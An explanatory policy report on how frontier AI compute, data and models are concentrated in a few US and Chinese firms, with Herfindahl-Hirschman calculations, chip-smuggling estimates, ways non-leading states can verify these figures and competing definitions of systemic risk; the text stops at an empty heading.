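# Concentration of Power in Frontier AI and How Non-Leading States Can Oversee It

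## Frontier AI, the states that build it and the states that do not

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. A handful of companies in the United States and China build these models, and people in almost every country use them or are affected by others' use. Governments elsewhere therefore depend on a technology whose main properties are decided abroad, under foreign law. Researchers and officials disagree about how dangerous this arrangement is and how much an outside government can do to check that developers are handling the dangers well.

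Frontier models are a type of general-purpose AI model. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing text, producing computer code or operating a computer, and other companies build products on top of it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gave the term a legal definition, based on a model's "significant generality" and its use as a component in other systems. A small model that handles a hundred tasks passably is general-purpose but far from the frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats frontier models as the general-purpose models at or near the state of the art.

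"State of the art" is hard to define in a statute, so some lawmakers instead set thresholds for the number of computing operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 operations. The EU uses a lower threshold of 10^25, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", a term that EU law ties to high-impact capabilities. Both thresholds are imperfect proxies for capability, because they stay fixed as the frontier advances and an inefficient training run could exceed either one without producing a leading model.

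### Making a model and running it

A developer needs data, skilled people and compute. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, puts the cost of acquiring these for a leading system, starting from scratch, at hundreds of millions of dollars. The data are an immense number of examples from across the internet, which workers collect, filter and often label by hand. The skilled people range from research scientists to data labellers. "Compute", short for computing resources, means specialised chips and the software and infrastructure that run them. Engineers also use the word for an amount of calculation, as in the thresholds above.

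Some developers own their compute, while others rent it, often from a hyperscaler, a company that has very large data centres and sells computing to outsiders. The companies usually listed as hyperscalers are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. A few owners hold most of the world's AI compute, which is one reason so few companies can compete at the frontier.

A model acquires its abilities through training. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training refines the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or solutions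 that a computer confirms are correct. Developers usually combine the finished model with other software, such as a chat interface, web access and filters for harmful requests, and the whole product is called an AI system. For example, ChatGPT is a system that uses the model GPT-5.

Running a trained model is called inference. It happens every time somebody asks the model a question, and it takes more compute than it used to because newer models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. But a single run still needs only a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. A country with a modest data centre can run a model it could never have trained, as long as it can get the weights.

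A government that uses a closed-weight model depends on the developer, which keeps the weights on servers it controls and takes users' requests over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, change the model or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, anybody can download and run the weights, so a government doesn't have to rely on the developer's goodwill. The Paris company Mistral, for example, released the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026 and advertised it to customers who want to host AI themselves. But Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall open weights after release, that users can more easily strip out the safeguards, and that misuse happens where no developer is monitoring it.

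### Built in one place, harmful in another

The case for paying attention to developers, as well as to the businesses that use their models, starts from this split between training and use. Schwab and colleagues argue that training gives a model its capabilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them. Their example is sexual imagery of children. The developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether a model can produce it, but if it can, someone may do so wherever the model is available.

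A regulator that examines only a product built on a frontier model can miss some of the model's capabilities. Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling assistant that runs on such a model. The health regulator can examine how the assistant handles appointments and patient records. That examination would not reveal that the same model can find exploitable flaws in hospital software, because nobody at the hospital asks the assistant to do so.

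It is a simplification to say that a model's capabilities are fixed in training. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come after pre-training, through post-training, extra compute at the time of use, and added software that lets a model plan and use tools. Anyone with access to the weights can do some of this. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation spreads capability cheaply, even from closed models, but it needs a stronger model to copy and so cannot by itself advance the frontier. Still, a company that adapts a model and adds abilities to it seldom knows everything the model acquired in its original training, and the government that supervises the company knows less.

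Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, divide the world into developer states, where companies build the underlying models, and deployer states, where businesses adapt them. Rules are easier to enforce against deployers. They are inside the country, so regulators can collect fines without help from a foreign authority. They also tend to be numerous and of ordinary size, without the market power and salaries that let big technology firms outmatch their regulators. But Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer concede that deployers cannot mitigate every risk of a general-purpose model, and that rules for a few large companies operating from abroad are much harder to enforce.

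### Leading states, non-leading states and middle powers

A leading state is one that hosts developers of frontier models. At present, the leading states are the United States and China, which together also have a large share of the world's top AI researchers, computing power and investment (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Every other state is non-leading, whatever its size or wealth.

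Hosting matters because a state can license, tax and inspect a company on its territory and compel its staff to answer questions. It can also decide who abroad gets the product. For some weeks in June 2026, the US government cut off all foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI would expose other countries' economic, social and political systems to decisions made elsewhere. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, says in an interview with Reed (2026) that by default, most countries outside the two leaders take on all of the risk and almost none of the benefit.

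Non-leading states differ widely in what they can do about the concentration of power in frontier AI, and the literature reserves the term "middle power" for those with some influence over the outcome. Definitions of the group vary. Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* applies the term to "most advanced economies that are not the US or China", such as Germany, France, Japan and South Korea. It also includes India, which stretches the meaning of "advanced". Schwab and colleagues instead define an AI middle power by its position in the AI economy. Such a jurisdiction hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate models during development, but its market, regional influence or lawmaking lets it affect how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate.

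The two definitions treat Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil differently. None would make a list of the most advanced economies, so a definition by wealth would leave them out of a study of who is trying to oversee AI. Kenya comes last of twenty jurisdictions on a composite score of national weight that Schwab and colleagues built from economic, military, diplomatic and other indicators. But all three countries, along with Chile, have drafted bills that would require providers of general-purpose AI to evaluate their models, assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. Outside the EU, no other instrument in the survey would combine all of these as binding duties. None of the four bills had become law when the survey closed on 30 July 2026, so they are evidence only of intent. Brazil, however, already has more binding provisions on general-purpose AI in force, in its criminal, judicial and electoral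 rules, than any other jurisdiction in the sample except the EU.

Leicht was asking how a country can share in AI-driven growth and keep some bargaining power, and it makes sense to sort countries by industrial strength for that purpose. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), which the think tank FAI also published, uses a looser test. It counts as middle powers those nations that have significant institutional and industrial capacity but cannot develop frontier AI, and it separates them from the least developed nations, which lack functioning economies and bureaucracies to transform. Brazil would plainly qualify under that wording, and Kenya and Nigeria arguably would. The broader definition by position fits questions of oversight better because the countries it groups together share the practical problem that the developer is out of reach.

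### France and Canada at the boundary

France and Canada are hard to place in either group because they host companies that train their own general-purpose models, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Schwab and colleagues count a state as hosting a frontier developer only if a company headquartered there has trained a model using at least 10^26 operations, California's threshold. Neither country met that test as of 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates. In December 2024, Hacker and his co-authors, who did not use a numerical test, named France alongside the United States and China as home to the companies that build the most advanced systems.

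Mistral has since moved closer to the line. In early October 2026 it previewed Mistral Large 4, a model with one trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active at a time. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the company trained it from scratch over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. He gives no count of operations, but the hardware allows a rough one. Two months is about 5 million seconds. A chip of this type can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 percent of that, or 10^15. Then

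4,000 chips × 5 × 10^6 seconds × 10^15 operations per second = 2 × 10^25 operations.

Faster, lower-precision arithmetic could double the figure. The three further weeks of training mentioned in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) would add perhaps a third. The total would still be between about 2 and 6 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold and below California's. France is thus probably home to the maker of a model that EU law presumes to carry systemic risk, while remaining a non-leading state by California's threshold. Mistral's chief scientist places the model at the frontier of open-weight models, which is a lower standard than the frontier of all models.

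Canada's case depends as much on who owns Cohere and where it is based as on numerical measures. Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, concentrates on models for businesses and governments, according to Digital Journal's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026). In September 2026 it reached terms to combine with the German developer Aleph Alpha. The combined firm keeps the Cohere name, Soltys (2026) reports in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, and Cohere has announced dual headquarters in Berlin and Toronto. A test based on headquarters would therefore place it in both Germany and Canada. The following month the Canadian government committed to an equity investment of up to $1.6 billion, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). As a shareholder, the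 government could ask Cohere questions that a foreign regulator cannot, but it would also have a financial interest in the answers.

Neither case changes the wider picture much. If Mistral trained a model using more than 10^26 operations next year, France would gain direct authority over one frontier developer but still have none over the American and Chinese developers whose models its hospitals, banks and ministries may also use. The leading states face the same limit with each other, since the United States has no direct authority over any developer in China.

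### Managing risk, overseeing it and regulating it

AI developers do their own risk management, which means identifying a model's dangers, measuring them, reducing them, and deciding whether what remains is acceptable. Most of this work is still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable.

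Oversight means that somebody outside the developer checks whether its risk management is adequate, with or without the power to compel changes. Regulation means making binding rules with consequences for breaking them. Schwab and colleagues give good reasons to distinguish the two, which people often conflate. Eleven of their twenty jurisdictions have set up a body with a mandate to evaluate AI, but of those bodies only the EU's AI Office can act on what an evaluation finds; the rest can only evaluate and advise. Rules without oversight are also common. Nearly 70 percent of the absolute prohibitions in their sample have no mechanism for detecting a breach.

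An outside overseer's work has five steps, which the earlier hospital example can illustrate. First, before a new model arrives, the overseer works out what widespread hacking ability would do to a health service that runs on old software. Second, it tests the model by setting it hacking exercises in a sealed environment and recording how far it gets. Third, it separately verifies the developer's claims, such as that its filters block requests for attack code, which requires evidence about the filters as well as the model. Fourth, once the model is in use, the overseer has to be told of incidents, so someone must have a duty or a reason to report them and know whom to call. Finally, the overseer acts. If it has power over the developer, it can demand a fix or take the model off the market. If it doesn't, it can still warn hospitals, change what the state buys, or pass its findings to a government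 with more power over the developer.

A non-leading state can attempt each of these steps, but most require something that the developer or its home government holds: the model itself, the internal test results, or news of a failure. The state's first question is when the concentration of frontier AI in a few companies and two countries becomes dangerous in itself, rather than just the usual result of high costs in a new industry. Its second question is what it can check about a model it did not build, made by a company it cannot license.

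## Measuring who holds the compute, the data and the models

Counting AI chips by owner, by user or by location often assigns them to different companies and countries. Anthropic trains models on chips that Amazon owns. Alibaba has rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia that belong to a company registered in Singapore. A government measuring the concentration of frontier AI has to decide which count to use, and one common index of concentration is more than ten times higher on one count than on another. Data and models need different measures because people can copy them.

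### Ownership, use and location

Most published figures on compute come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates ownership, use and location separately. It converts chips of different makes into H100-equivalents so that it can add them up. To do this, it divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A Google TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

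The five hyperscalers together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 25%, mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies combined had just over 5%. Outsiders can't see these companies' inventories, so Epoch AI uses earnings statements, analysts' figures and press reports to estimate how many chips the main suppliers have delivered, then divides the chips among the buyers. Because both steps involve guesses, it runs the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs (Monte Carlo simulation) and reports the median and the range that holds the middle 90% of results.

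A chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as Microsoft's in these figures. Identifying who uses the chips requires other evidence, which varies in quality by developer. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it rents had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Analysts can estimate the number of chips from this capacity if they know roughly which types of chip are installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) relied partly on an estimate of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic in an internal OpenAI memo. A competitor's guess is weak evidence on its own, but Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at Amazon's Indiana campus alone and rented many more chips elsewhere, so a total above one million is plausible.

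Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the hardest to estimate. Their parent companies own enormous numbers of chips but do not publish how they divide them between frontier models and other work, such as selecting advertisements. Google also rents chips to outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore gives wide intervals for these two. The last two columns below are calculated from the medians.

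| Developer | Median use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

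The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if the delay is one quarter and about 12 million if it is two. The five developers would then have 38% of the world's working AI compute in the first case and 51% in the second. Epoch concluded in May 2026 that they probably had less than half. That still looks right, though a two-quarter delay would put their share at about half.

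The third thing to count is location. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The method relies on customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so an analyst can track most of the world's supply from one place. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute was 78%.

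An older estimate used a different method and got a similar American share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) listed individual machines and found about 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China. The list covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, so the Chinese figure in particular may reflect which machines the compilers found.

### Two formulas

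Economists have two standard ways to turn shares into a single number. If s₁ is the largest holder's percentage share, s₂ the next largest, and so on, the top-five share is

C₅ = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅.

The 71% above is a top-five share. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how much each of the five holds. It would still be 71% if Google owned 67% and the other four owned 1% each.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index deals with this by squaring each share before adding:

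HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

Squaring each holder's percentage share gives large holders more weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, five equal holders score 5 × 20² = 2,000, and a thousand equal holders score 1,000 × 0.1² = 10.

For the five developers in the table, the index is 809 + 668 + 377 + 264 + 101 = 2,219. They would count as highly concentrated under the merger guidelines that the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023, which set the threshold at 1,800. Under the 2010 edition, the threshold was 2,500, and they would count as only moderately concentrated. The European Commission's 2004 guidelines treated mergers most strictly above 2,000.

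But an index calculated among only five companies can never fall below 2,000, so it will pass the 1,800 line whatever the data. It is more informative to measure the five against everyone who uses AI compute. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running, OpenAI's share would fall to about 11% and SpaceXAI's to about 4%, and the five together would contribute only about 325 points. Other users would add to that, some perhaps substantially, since Google's advertising systems and the internal laboratories at Microsoft and Amazon also run on many chips.

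The index for countries is much higher. The United States contributes 72² = 5,184 and China 10² = 100, for a total of 5,284. The remaining 18% would add at most 324, if one country held all of it, so the index lies between 5,284 and about 5,600. No competition authority has a threshold for countries, which do not compete for customers as firms do, but the index is useful for comparing concentration across years.

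Ownership falls in between. Google's 25% contributes 625, and Meta's share of roughly 10% adds another 100. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together have about 36%, which adds at least 432, the figure for an equal split. The total is about 1,160 before counting smaller owners. These three calculations use slightly different dates and totals, so the exact numbers matter less than the ordering. AI compute is spread over many users, belongs to fewer owners, and is overwhelmingly in one country.

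The same figures contradict a circulating claim that three companies hold two thirds of the world's AI compute. The closest Epoch AI headline is about five companies. Meta holds about 10%, so Google, Amazon and Microsoft would together hold at most 61% even if Oracle owned nothing. The error may come from confusing AI chips with cloud computing in general, where those three are the largest providers.

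All of these figures are about a year old, which is a long time in a field where the computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Compute has also moved between users. During 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceX, which moved a large block of compute from one row of the table to another without any change of owner. Epoch AI also calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started at 20% of world compute and kept growing a third faster than the rest of the industry, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. This is an illustration, and the money might run out first, but it suggests that the low index for users may rise.

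### Data

Neither formula works well for data. Shares of compute add up to 100% because only one customer can use a given chip at full capacity, but any number of developers can hold the same data, such as a copy of Wikipedia. Concentration depends on the data that one developer can use and its rivals can't, which is much harder to see.

Web crawls, which are bulk copies of public web pages, are the easiest kind of data to examine. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes one that anyone can download, so outsiders can measure its size and see which languages it covers. Large developers also run their own crawlers and filter what they collect. This filtering can greatly affect the resulting model, but it happens inside the company.

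Publishers, image libraries and online forums sell licenses to their archives. An observer can count the announced contracts and note which are exclusive, but the price and exact terms are usually confidential. Some contracts never become public, so the count is only a minimum.

User data is probably the hardest for a newcomer to match. OpenAI serves around one billion people, according to Epoch AI, and their questions and corrections could be valuable for training. But the number of users shows only how much data a company might collect. How much it keeps and trains on depends on its privacy settings, its contracts with business customers and the law in each country. A regulator would have to ask the company, then find a way to check the answer.

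Open-weight developers disclose little more about their data than closed ones do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. There are exceptions outside that group. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its data and training code along with the weights. In New Zealand, a broadcaster has been building speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. The New Zealand case shows that a small institution can hold data that no large developer has, at least where there is little commercial demand for it.

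Databases of AI models sometimes record the size of the training set. This is useful, but it doesn't distinguish a trillion words of web text from a trillion words of expert work in physics. A public figure for data comparable to the 71% for compute would mean little until someone found a way to account for quality and exclusivity.

### Models

One can measure the concentration of models by adding up the compute used to train them. A chart by Poleg does this for each year using Epoch's database of notable models, dividing a multinational model's compute equally among its countries. The United States and China account for nearly all of the total. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that the database records the developer's own figure where there is one and otherwise relies on estimates. Some estimates are based on the hardware and how long it ran, as was the rough calculation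 for Mistral Large 4 in the previous section.

The share of training compute has two weaknesses as a measure. Developers of closed models have disclosed little, so Epoch AI has only limited figures for their training runs after early 2025. The final training run also uses only part of the compute that goes into developing a model. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI. A company with many chips can tolerate more failed experiments, which never appear in a database of models.

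Another approach is to measure how long a capability takes to become available to everybody, usually as the lag between closed models and open-weight ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's benchmark score, looks up when a proprietary model first reached that score, and counts the days in between. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

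Other methods give somewhat longer lags for the best open models. Mozilla reports Epoch's average as about four months, and arrives at 4.4 months itself from data on task length. That calculation starts from the longest tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled person, that a model can complete half of the time. The best closed models managed tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is the time that closed models took to grow by a factor of 1.74:

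5.5 months × log₂(1.74) ≈ 5.5 × 0.80 ≈ 4.4 months.

The lag depends on the pace of progress. If closed models doubled every four months instead, the same ratio would mean a lag of only 3.2 months, so open models would appear closer in time without having improved relative to closed ones.

The lag also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. If a ministry worried about hacking relied on an average over many benchmarks, it would therefore get the wrong date for when open-weight models will catch up.

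The choice of benchmark can also distort comparisons between open and closed models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that it is a mistake to judge all models on one fixed set of tests, because each test is informative only for models of a particular era. Open and closed models may both score near 100% on an old test and appear equal, and both may fail one that is too new. The paper also claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a sensation in January 2025, but that the open models of mid-2026 can do many of the same programming tasks as the closed models people pay for.

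A lag of three to seven months means that a developer's lead over the public is short, even though the chips are in few hands. This helps a non-leading state only to a limited extent. The comparison covers only released models, so the true lag is longer than measured if a developer keeps its best model to itself. And the strongest open-weight model comes from China, the other leading state.

### How the figures mislead

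The ownership figures for China leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many there were by the end of 2025, using two methods because every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. The supply-side method starts with indictments and press investigations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The buyer-side method multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the amount each one sells, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

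The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers assumed that outsiders had noticed about a quarter of all smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, fall within the same range. They offer only limited support, because the researchers borrowed much of their vendor calculation from the Center's work, which ChinaTalk also extended.

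Later evidence points towards the upper half of the interval. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports, from its own data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to electricity, that would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The figure is from December 2026, so some of the chips may have arrived after the period the other estimate covers.

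By the median estimate, smuggled compute makes up about a third of all Chinese compute but only 3% of the global stock, so it matters a great deal for China but has very little effect on the world index. Moving three percentage points from the United States to China would lower the national index from 5,284 to about 4,930. A state that relies on the index alone could miss a development that doubled China's capacity.

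Rented capacity is even harder to assign to one country. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's compute. Much of the remote use is legal. The main example is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented chips to Alibaba and reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of them, though it later said it had identified substantially all of the chips at other warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Either way, most of Megaspeed's chips would count as Singaporean by owner, Southeast Asian by location and Chinese by use.

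A count of compute by location credits a country with every data centre on its soil, even though hosting a data centre does not necessarily give the country any computing power of its own. In 2025 Malaysia's government looked into reports that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the results home (Fortune, 2025).

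Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that a country's place in the supply chain, from materials to finished models, depends on whether one counts its companies or the activity on its territory. Switzerland is linked to nine positions in the chain through companies headquartered there, but to only one through activity on its territory. Vietnam is linked to one position through its own companies and four through activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link shows government control.

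The choice of unit can also distort comparisons. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, 何 reports, because it relies more on weaker chips. Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for that difference but reflects only peak arithmetic speed, and running a model also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A country's share of H100-equivalents may therefore differ noticeably from its share of the agents that the world's chips could run.

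Finally, the intervals are wide enough to change the ranking of developers. DeepMind may have used more compute than OpenAI in December 2025, or little more than half as much. The index is less sensitive to this uncertainty. Among the five developers, it would rise from 2,219 to about 2,450 if DeepMind's use was at the top of its interval and the other medians are right, and it would barely change if DeepMind's use was at the bottom.

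### How a state can repeat the count

A government can check these estimates itself. Large data centres are difficult to hide, since each needs a big building, rows of cooling equipment and a connection to the electricity grid. Satellite images show all of these, and building and power permits often give the planned capacity in megawatts. An analyst can then convert megawatts into chips. OpenAI's figures imply about 52,000 H100-equivalents for every 100 megawatts at the end of 2023 and about 92,000 at the end of 2025, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. The analyst therefore needs to know roughly when the operator installed the chips, and whether it has used all the power that the permit allows.

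Tracking sites in this way still misses most of the world's compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Epoch AI was following more than 60 very large data centres, running or under construction, with capacity equal to about 12 million H100s. That was roughly 27% of deployed AI compute. Only three of the 60 largest were in China. Outsiders can estimate the capacity of sites there too. Epoch AI, for example, puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

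Governments can also use power figures to spot implausible purchases. In one American smuggling case, a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. An official in Thailand's energy ministry could have noticed the discrepancy without inspecting any chips.

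Trade data offer a second check, because every shipment should appear in the records of two countries. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap if exporters lied to Malaysian officials about the goods or their destination and Chinese importers had no reason to lie. Misclassification could also explain some of it. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced diverted chips through six months of government and trade records and said its count almost certainly understated the true volume.

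Customs statistics can mislead even when nobody is cheating. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) estimates that the United States should be importing around 15% of the world's chip production, but official figures show only 3% of world imports. Many chips enter a country inside finished computers and phones, which customs officers record under other headings, so a count of loose chips misses them. Transit hubs also make the records harder to interpret. The Next Web (2026) reported that Hong Kong re-exported $124 billion worth of chips to mainland China in the first five months of 2026, more than half of the mainland's chip imports. The exporting country and the mainland may both record such chips as trade with Hong Kong.

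All of this work can be done without secret intelligence. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's list of AI computing clusters alongside monthly import figures, and labelled the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because little is known about China's infrastructure. A central bank or statistics office in another country could do the same.

A state through which chips pass can also inspect the shipments. The OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers seized 72 AI servers there in June 2026. The servers had been declared as computer components and were bound for another Asian country. They were worth $13 million, about 0.4% of the gap that Juniewicz found in the trade figures for the two previous years.

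## Deciding when concentration is a systemic risk

An index of 5,284 shows that most of the world's AI compute is in one country, but not what harm would follow if that country cut off its customers or one of its companies failed. Some concentrated markets are harmless. If a single developer supplied every model that writes greeting cards, its collapse would do little damage, because the card companies would find another supplier. A government that wants to act on concentration has to show how it could cause serious harm and how far that harm could spread. Such a danger is usually called a "systemic risk", but the term has at least three meanings in AI policy, and concentration fits some of them and only doubtfully fits others.

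### Three meanings of "systemic"

The oldest meaning of systemic risk comes from finance. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, defines it as a risk of disruption to financial services. The disruption must result from damage to all or part of the financial system and be capable of "serious negative consequences for the real economy", meaning the households and businesses outside finance. A bank's failure would meet this definition if it stopped other companies from paying wages, but not if only the bank's shareholders lost money. The part that fails doesn't have to be advanced, so a forty-year-old payments program could qualify.

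Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by what a model can do. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, breaks the definition into three essential characteristics, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the businesses that build on the model and their customers.

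The two definitions can give opposite answers. If every hospital in a country scheduled operations with the same old, mediocre model and it went offline for a week, that would be a clear systemic failure in the financial sense, adapted to health care. It probably wouldn't be one under Article 3(65), because any model can go offline, however weak it is. Conversely, a frontier model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen could pose a systemic risk under EU law even if hardly anyone depends on it.

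Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report uses a third meaning, defining systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. It notes that the EU uses the term differently. The report's definition can include dependence on a few suppliers, since dependence grows with deployment.

### Concentration in the EU Code

The Code gives concentration of power a minor place. Appendix 1.1 includes "risks from concentration of power" in a long list of examples that developers draw on when they look for systemic risks, along with major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure and threats to privacy. But it is not among the four risks that every signatory must assess under Appendix 1.4, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

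A developer therefore has different duties for concentration than for the four specified risks. For each specified risk, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explain which tiers would be acceptable. For concentration, the developer first decides whether the risk arises from its model at all, and can stop the analysis if it concludes that the risk does not. Otherwise, it may use another standard where capability tiers are unsuitable.

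Capability tiers would work poorly for concentration, because testing a model can show that it writes working attack code but not how many banks would stop working without it. The Code lists the number of business users and end users as a possible source of systemic risk, so a developer can record dependence there. But each developer sees only its own customers, and can't tell how many of them use the same fallback or whether that fallback could serve them all at once. Finding out would require a view of the whole market, and the Code places its commitments on individual developers.

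### The International AI Safety Reports

The two editions of the International AI Safety Report treat concentration very differently. The first, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had a section on market concentration and single points of failure. It defined single points of failure as parts of a larger system whose failure disrupts the whole. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of the report, the other systemic risks in that edition were labour markets, the global divide in AI research, the environment, privacy and copyright.

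The 2025 edition described concentration as persistent and hard to reverse. A developer pays the high cost of training a model once and can spread it over a growing number of customers, whose data can improve the next model. Successful smaller rivals tend to become acquisition targets. The report's conclusions about the consequences were much less certain. It found little research on predicting single points of failure in AI and no established method for modelling how one failure would spread through other systems.

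In the 2026 edition, the chapter on systemic risks covers only labour markets and human autonomy. India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists concentration of power among the edition's subjects in his foreword, but the table of contents has no section on it. Single points of failure now appear in a discussion of why AI risks are hard to manage. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to risks arising at the frontier of capability, partly to avoid duplicating a United Nations panel. They also note that wider adoption has expanded the potential points of failure, and nothing in the edition suggests that the danger has shrunk.

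### A test with three conditions

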